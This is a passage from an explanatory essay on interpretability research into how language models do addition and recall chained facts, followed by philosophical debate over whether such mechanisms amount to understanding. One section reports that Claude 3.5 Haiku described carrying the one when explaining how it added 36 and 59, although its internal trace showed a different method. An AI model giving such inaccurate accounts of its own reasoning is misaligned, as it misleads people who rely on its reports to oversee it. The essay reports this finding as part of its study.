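In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough to keep performance high. To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers compared the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems that a simple rule covers, such as "the total ends in 5" or "the first number is even". They counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

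A long enough list of rules will match some neurons by chance, so the ablations are better evidence than the matches. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The researchers then used each problem's numbers and correct result to identify the rules that should apply to it, and removed only neurons that match those rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of other important neurons reduced it much less.

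The model's method of adding is neither memorisation nor an algorithm. About half a million sums have a total of up to 1,000, so 3,200 neurons can't include one for each sum, but no single step handles all the sums either. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of a group of answers, and the model gives the answer whose logit ends up highest. Its mistakes are consistent with this. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

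The combination may be more organised than Nikankin and colleagues' term "unordered" suggests. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later neurons instead of promoting an answer directly.

The heuristics also developed gradually, unlike the sudden change in small networks that grok. The researchers examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. Removing the heuristic neurons greatly reduced the model's accuracy at every stage, and they found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced. Pythia might have memorised some sums before step 23,000, but probably few, since it was still bad at arithmetic.

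### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how models represent the numbers themselves. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activations for a number turned out to combine a straight line with several circles. On one circle a number returns to the same place every 2 steps, and on the others every 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for the version with four circles:

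activations for a ≈ C × [a, and cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fixed grid of weights. In GPT-J, this formula replaces a list of 4,096 activations with nine numbers.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the small networks that learned modular addition. For 36 + 59:

| Steps per circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Total |
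|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight line can separate 95 from 195. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94, but they are 36° apart on the circle of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added along the line alone.

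To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with an approximation of the right ones. They then measured how far the logit of the right answer rose, in the layer where the effect was largest:

| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
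| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect. It did better than the directions of greatest variation, even though those can follow any shape. The helix therefore seems to keep what matters for addition and drop much of the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations completely.

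This is good evidence that GPT-J adds with the helix, but GPT-J also stores other information about numbers. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
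3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the total.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few heads, convert that helix into logits.

Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with simple periodic functions of the two numbers and their sum, the neurons performed about 75% as well as with their real inputs.

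The third step, which does the adding, remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine sines and cosines using the same identities as the clock procedure in small networks, but they could not isolate this calculation. It is therefore still unclear whether GPT-J calculates the sum or recalls it. A helix for 95 at the final position shows only how the model represents its answer. If GPT-J had looked up 36 + 59 in a table and then represented the result like any other number, the same helix would appear and affect the logits in the same way.

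Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for the total compelling evidence that all three models add angles. This claim seems too strong. They acknowledge that adding angles may be only one of several methods a model uses, and the helix for the total had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### A rough estimate and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Its 30 million units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others, then changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed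 as the trace predicted.

The method has large gaps. The substitute does not match the model exactly, so each trace contains error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes the attention weights as given and doesn't explain them. Lindsey and colleagues found the traces satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

The trace for 36 + 59 splits into two paths. The rough path estimates the total, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for totals near 92. The exact path finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for totals ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, and neither path carries a one. If Llama adds in a similar way, this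 might explain why it didn't need the coordinates where an earlier search seemed to find its carry.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens. But the trace for its original answer showed the two paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, separately from learning to add.

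The feature for 6 and 9 works like one cell in a table of single-digit sums. It is a stored item, but it applies to 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums, since either number can come first. It is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One list of astronomical measurements, for example, has periods of about 39 minutes, and the feature is active where the model predicts that a period starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45.

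A model must also handle sums that are only one step in a calculation. In a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9. Other features respond to the unfinished multiplication, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result and answers 27.

### Where the three accounts disagree

Some of the differences between these accounts come from the level at which the researchers looked. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave on the circle of ten that peaks when the total t ends in 5:

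input = cos(36° × (t − 5))

This is 1 for totals ending in 5, 0.81 for those ending in 4 or 6, and negative for those ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. If the neuron activates only above some threshold, it will look like a heuristic for totals with certain last digits. A neuron that reads the line or the largest circle could likewise look like a heuristic for a range of totals. So the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified may be reading a helix. Haiku's rough path would then correspond to the line and the largest circle, and its exact path to the circle of ten.

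The accounts disagree about how the model combines two numbers into a total. If it multiplies sines and cosines, it uses the same calculation for every sum. If it uses features for pairs of last digits, it relies on a small table of stored results, as people do when they add in columns. If it uses a collection of overlapping rules, it may not compute the total at any single point.

Ablations could help decide between these possibilities. Removing the stored result for 6 and 9 should mainly affect sums of numbers ending in those digits, while disrupting a multiplication on the circle of ten should damage the last digit of every sum. The question remains open for GPT-J after the helix experiments, and the traces from Haiku may not apply to it, because different models may add in different ways. How numbers are split into tokens probably matters too. In GPT-J, 36 is a single token, but in Gemma-2-9B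 each digit is a separate token, so the model must also combine the digits.

### Symbols, word problems and code

A model with a general way of adding should use it however the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) by giving three Llama models the same problems as bare symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

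For each format, the researchers listed the later-layer neurons that most affected the answer, then kept only those on all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, the model could still do nearly as well when the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced the other late-layer neurons with their averages. Ablating the shared neurons badly damaged performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

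These tests leave the attention heads and the first half of the model intact, so they show that the three formats share late steps, but not how the model identifies which numbers to add in a story about apples.

Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair failures on problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing. They conclude that most failures occur because the same neurons have the wrong activations, not because the model uses a different circuit for each format.

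The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. The successful run had already solved the same problem, and a probe can read the answer from Llama-3-8B's activations at the final position from layer 19 onwards. Copying neurons from layer 16 and later may therefore insert a finished answer, like moving a looked-up entry from one run of the table program to another. The repair shows that the model can use the same neurons' activations in either format, but the failed run could have gone wrong much earlier.

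The researchers also checked whether each shared neuron followed the same kinds of rules in all three formats. Only 31% matched exactly, though 54% did for addition. But a neuron can follow several rules, and the sets of rules for any two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average, where 1 means identical. Shared neurons probably do similar, though often not identical, work in each format.

### One stored fact or two

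A model can calculate a sum, but it has to store some facts, because no calculation leads from the word "Texas" to the word "Austin". It can either store a separate answer to each question or combine a smaller number of stored facts to produce the answers.

Suppose a language model has to name the state capital for each of 1,000 American cities. It could store 1,000 separate answers, or it could store which state each city is in and the capital of each of the 50 states. The second method needs 1,050 facts, slightly more than the first. But if the model also has to name the governor of each city's state, the second method needs only 50 more facts, while the first needs another 1,000.

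Lindsey and colleagues tested how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting features that promote capitals in general made the model give answers that were not capitals.

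The most direct test changes the intermediate step from Texas to California. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital.

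However, Sacramento is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so the swap would produce the same result if the swapped features carried that answer. The researchers identified separate features for saying "Sacramento" and left them out of the swap, but this separation depends on how they grouped and labelled the features. A stricter test would take the California features from a prompt with a different answer, such as one about the state's largest city, and check whether the Dallas prompt still gives "Sacramento".

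Lindsey and colleagues also substituted places that are not US states. This worked too, but sometimes took a larger change to the activations, so those results are weaker evidence of how the model answers ordinary questions.

They also report that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, in which Dallas promotes "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. The swap shows that the two-step route can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs without intervention.

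### Repeating the test on neurons

The Dallas result might depend on the substitute model, but in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar steps without a substitute by working directly with the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, with roles such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

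The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's first choice in line with their labels, but adjusting the group for the general idea of a state did not change it. This supports the two-step account, although the researchers chose the factor for each group, and most of the traced neurons were not in any of the six.

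Changing the activation of just one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. For the Dallas question, the model would answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". This would be expected if the model finds the state but then fails to find its capital. But the question also mentions a state, so "Texas" might just be the next most likely word once "Austin" becomes less likely.

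### Facts spread over many neurons

Even a single fact, such as who wrote the fourth Gospel, can be stored in more than one place in a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what individual neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

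One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron therefore supplies a word common to both facts rather than storing either one, and other parts of the model have to determine when that word is appropriate.

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. They report that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and that models recall facts through several paths that people can interpret, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. If one path fails, others can still lead to the answer, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

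When a model can recall a fact through several paths, it is also harder to show that the model has lost it. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact.

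### A date that needs both memory and arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues traced one prompt that combines a stored fact with a sum. Haiku had to fill in the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal publishes one volume a year and the first appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The last two digits are the sum of 36 and 59, although the citation contains neither a plus sign nor the number 59.

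The trace contained five of the features that the researchers had already seen in simple sums, including the one for adding 6 and 9. It also contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

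The model can't calculate when *Polymer* was founded, so it must have stored something about the date. It also stores the digit sum, but uses it for bare sums and astronomical measurements as well as for citations. In the bare sum, the model then uses a rough estimate to choose among the totals with the right last digit. At least in these traced examples, a single answer can depend on a stored fact, a heuristic and a step shared by many other problems.

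## Whether finding a mechanism shows that a model understands

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a stored result for 6 and 9. Someone could accept this finding and still wonder whether Haiku understands addition. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and their accounts require different kinds of evidence.

Philosophers mostly agree that understanding takes more than true beliefs. A pupil who memorised the whole addition table would have 10,000 true beliefs about sums, but might have no idea why any of them was true.

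### What understanding adds to true belief

Knowing that an eclipse happened is different from understanding why it happened. According to a traditional view going back to Aristotle, the difference is knowledge of the cause. Grimm defends a version of this view in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014). He argues that we understand the causal relationship itself, such as the one between the Moon's position and the darkness, rather than a proposition about it.

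On this account, evidence of understanding should show that a model's internal steps depend on one another as things in the world do. Haiku's answers about state capitals provide some evidence of this. When researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as the correct answer does when the state changes.

Philosophers often say that someone who understands can "grasp" how things fit together. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that they usually leave readers to imagine what grasping involves. Alison Hills describes grasping as a set of abilities. On her account, someone who understands why something is true can explain it, infer it from the reason for it, and do the same in similar cases.

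Haiku's false claim that it had carried the one matters less here than one might expect, because it still gave a correct explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95. Hills would want to know whether Haiku could adapt that explanation to a new case, such as a sum in base nine. Looking inside the model would help to check that it hadn't stored the new case too.

Henk de Regt ties understanding to the ability to use a theory, which scientists have if they can recognise its typical consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit its walls harder and more often. By contrast, the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted positions almost perfectly but showed no sign of a usable theory of the forces. A model would provide better evidence of understanding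 if it could predict which way a force changes in an unfamiliar system, and if it used the same internal variables for both rough and exact answers.

Kareem Khalifa doubts that understanding requires any special ability beyond those needed to know a correct explanation. In his view, understanding improves as someone's grasp of explanations comes closer to scientific knowledge, which scientists reach by comparing rival explanations. A model might meet this standard by considering several explanations and dropping one when the evidence counts against it. Researchers would also need to show that the comparison affects the model's conclusion, perhaps by altering the evidence partway through the model's reasoning. A circuit for addition is not enough, because it doesn't compare explanations.

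### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand is to see connections, which is close to the view of explanation as unification. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. It requires a feature, which in their usage is a direction in the model's activations that responds to all of them.
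- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, such as that a bridge is in San Francisco. It requires learned links between features and, if the situation changes, a way to update them.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. It requires a compact circuit that works out the answers for a whole class of inputs.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. It activates for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, for descriptions that don't name it, and for photographs. It activates most strongly only for that bridge, so it isn't a feature for bridges in general. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

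That experiment shows that the feature can control the output, but it activates the feature more strongly than any ordinary input does, so it fails the matching condition of Craver and colleagues. Setting the feature to a value it takes on ordinary texts would better test how Claude uses it.

Beckmann and Queloz compare an MLP's handling of facts to a switchboard. In a simplified case, one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight connects it to another neuron that represents "in San Francisco". Real models spread each concept over many neurons, but their weights can still connect the two.

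The links in this example stay fixed after training, whereas the Othello network updates its record of the board after every move. A version trained on random games based its predictions mainly on the squares that made a move legal. In a version trained on championship games, distant squares also affected the predictions. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network treats the board as a system of related facts.

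Their best example of principled understanding is the small network that learned to add modulo 113. During training, a circuit that adds angles replaced its memorised sums. They argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, since it relies on geometric facts, unifies many sums and extends to new ones. They also count weight decay, the training penalty on large weights, as a pursuit of simplicity that helps justify the result. This last point is doubtful, because the researchers chose the penalty and the network never compared its circuit with a rival, as Khalifa's standard would require.

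The circuit also stays the same once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on a problem. In the ARC puzzles, which test for fluid understanding, the solver sees a few examples of how a grid of coloured squares changes and has to give the result for a new grid.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that language models understand as people do. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, with little central control. When a Claude 3.5 model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. Another responds to "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball while suppressing the alternatives.

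Jack Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate some of these mechanisms. A small change to a weight raises the model's average error sharply if many inputs rely on that weight, but even a large change barely affects the average if only a few do. When the researchers removed components that few inputs rely on, models became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but they could still do most logical reasoning.

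Because the mechanisms run in parallel, a model can contain a good one and still produce its answer through another. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of simple arguments, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. The model is then more likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than one that some apples are institutions.

People rely on shortcuts too, but according to Beckmann and Queloz, people can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases. Language models lack this preference for economy. They have room for many mechanisms, and training keeps whatever helps to predict the next word. Good performance therefore can't show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many separate heuristics, and Beckmann and Queloz think this weakens the case for trusting it.

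The modular addition network shows that training can produce an economical solution when it penalises large weights and there is only one task to learn. This doesn't mean that training generally favours such solutions, and a language model has far more tasks to learn and far more capacity.

### Causes that may not represent anything

A sceptic could accept the causal evidence but deny that a feature represents anything. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model that simulates jet streams without a variable that stands for them. A classifier could find the jet streams in the simulated winds, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Perhaps the Othello network represents the board no more than the climate model represents jet streams.

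They give three replies. Linear probes can read the state of each square, so the network stores the board in a simple form. The directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, roughly reproducing the grid. Finally, editing the stored board changes the network's moves to match.

The grid is weak evidence of understanding, because Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of it in probes trained on random projections of the moves. The edits alone don't show understanding either, since changing the jet stream winds in a weather model would also change its forecast. They are more convincing when combined with the simple storage, which lets researchers change one disc without changing the rest of the board.

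Another problem is determining what a feature represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, what it stands for. An intervention can identify the vehicle without showing what its content is. For example, a feature that affects answers about cats might represent cats or only cat-shaped things.

Beckmann and Queloz point to a theory that training gives a feature its function. If training kept a feature because it helped with text about the Golden Gate Bridge, then it is a mistake for the feature to activate for another bridge. This explains how a feature can be wrong, but it doesn't determine which of two contents the feature has if both would have been equally useful in training.

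### Tacit knowledge as a shared cause

Causal role is also an easy test to pass because each cell of the adding table causes an answer. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) requires a cause that many answers share. It adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, in which knowing a rule tacitly is more than behaving in line with it but less than having it written down.

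Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour might fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and also the rule that they have slitted pupils. To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, the network must contain a structure that follows it and guides the answers. Davies set three conditions:

- The inputs and outputs have meanings.
- One internal cause, which he called a causal common factor, produces the answers to all inputs of the same kind, such as all questions about where the Eiffel Tower is.
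- Those inputs share a property that brings this cause into play.

Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations fail the last condition, because a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations only need to be similar enough to lead to the same processing. She points out that language models represent words with related meanings as similar lists of numbers.

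Her evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues' work on editing facts in models. After they changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower, it usually gave the new location for reworded questions too, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each question separately, the edit would have changed only one answer.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits didn't always carry over, and sometimes they affected unrelated facts. She also cites Hase and colleagues' results on where edits work, which pose a serious problem for her argument because an edit may insert a new shared cause instead of changing the one the model already had. It would be more direct evidence if removing a component left the model unable to answer any version of the question, though a backup path could hide the effect.

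Even if the evidence held up, it would show tacit knowledge, which is less than most philosophers mean by understanding. If the model's statements about the Eiffel Tower's location share a cause, the model has stored one fact instead of many separate sentences, but it might not grasp why the fact is true.

### Correct definitions and failed uses

A model can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

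They use such cases to question exams as tests of understanding. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. Let f*(x) be the correct judgement about an example x, and let f(x) be the judgement of the person or model taking the test. A keystone is a smallest set of examples, S, such that any human who judges all of them correctly must have the concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if

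f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model then passes a test that no human could pass without understanding the concept, but gets other cases wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to give an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

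The researchers also asked models for examples of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether each one fit the concept. On the same scale, disagreement between the two answers averaged 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. They see this as a sign that models hold conflicting versions of a concept.

A second, automated test asked models to write new questions, answer them and grade their own answers. The average score was 0.62, which the researchers call a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. But o3-mini scored 0.66 despite its near-perfect consistency in the other test, so the two tests must measure different things. The automated test also asked models to write slightly wrong answers and grade them, so a model could lose points just by failing to write a convincing mistake.

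The comparison with people is also incomplete. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they say no human who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one.

For Hills, failing to use a concept counts directly against understanding it, because applying an explanation to similar cases is part of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that defining a concept and using it may rely on different mechanisms, one of which might embody the concept. Finding a feature for a concept doesn't guarantee that the model will use it when a task requires it. These experiments measured only the models' answers, so they can't show which mechanisms produced the errors.

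### The same picture from two networks

A model that never makes a mistake might still lack the right internal structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that generate the same image of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The image shows the network's output for every possible input, so no further test of their outputs could tell the two networks apart.

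The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. For the second, the researchers gave the same arrangement of neurons random weights and trained it to copy the finished skull. They then turned each neuron's activations into a picture, as they could with the output.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in early layers and later neurons build on it. Changing certain weights alters one feature of the skull, such as the height of its mouth, and leaves the rest recognisable. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that aren't meaningful. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, because it stores one regularity in several pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

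An alignment map might reveal better-organised variables in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues divided its activations another way and changed its weights in random directions, but found the same disorder. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) concludes more generally that two representations can match in every observation and still differ under intervention.

The skull network had little need to learn that skulls are symmetrical, since it only had to draw one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified structure, as training on many sums did in modular addition, or might just add more fragments.

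Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials, but answered 10 in all three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-3 used different neural algorithms for different objects. GPT-3 could instead have used the same neurons for both and passed them worse information in the sentence about animals, as Naganna and colleagues proposed for word problems that a model can solve when they are written as bare symbols.

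Beckmann and Queloz can accept that a network is fractured and still credit it with knowing facts. The skull network gets every pixel right, but it seems to lack the principle of symmetry, which correct output doesn't supply.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A researcher can explain how a model works even if the model understands nothing. The adding table, for instance, is easy to explain completely but doesn't understand addition. A model might also contain a principle that nobody has found yet.

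Whether a model helps people understand the world is a separate question. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon often limits this understanding more than the complexity of the model's inner workings does. A network that detects skin cancer from photographs has strong evidence behind it, because doctors already know that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. A network that predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces has no comparable support. Knowing every circuit in it would show which features of a photograph it uses, but not why those features correlate with orientation, if they do.

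The same gap appears when researchers use language models to study human language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies Carl Craver and David Kaplan's requirement that at least some parts of an explanatory model must correspond to real parts and causes in the thing it explains. The attention heads that find the right name in GPT-2 explain how it finishes a sentence, but they help explain how people do so only if something in the brain plays a corresponding role.

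*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four requirements for explanations of the model itself. A good explanation should be about the network and not the larger system around it, refer to things that are actually in the network, trace step by step how causes lead to the output, and make predictions that could turn out false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's activations. The explanation "it adds" is only behaviourally faithful to the adding table.

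Explanatory faithfulness is a better standard than matching outputs, but a researcher still has to choose an alignment map before comparing a variable such as "carry" with a layer's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation, while Williams and colleagues deny that a network has a single true division into parts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression. A good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly, and random data has none. The explanation must also be short in a way that people can follow, because a compressed computer file doesn't usually help anyone understand the original. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and think that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true.

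Researchers may also want different kinds of explanation. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, sorts explanations by the level of organisation they describe, the method of analysis, the period they cover, and how widely they apply. By this scheme, two well-known accounts of modular addition don't conflict. Nanda and colleagues explained how one finished network calculates its answers, while Varma and colleagues explained why training favours such a circuit over memorised sums. The two teams that studied networks for combining shuffles did disagree, because both were describing how the finished networks find their answers.
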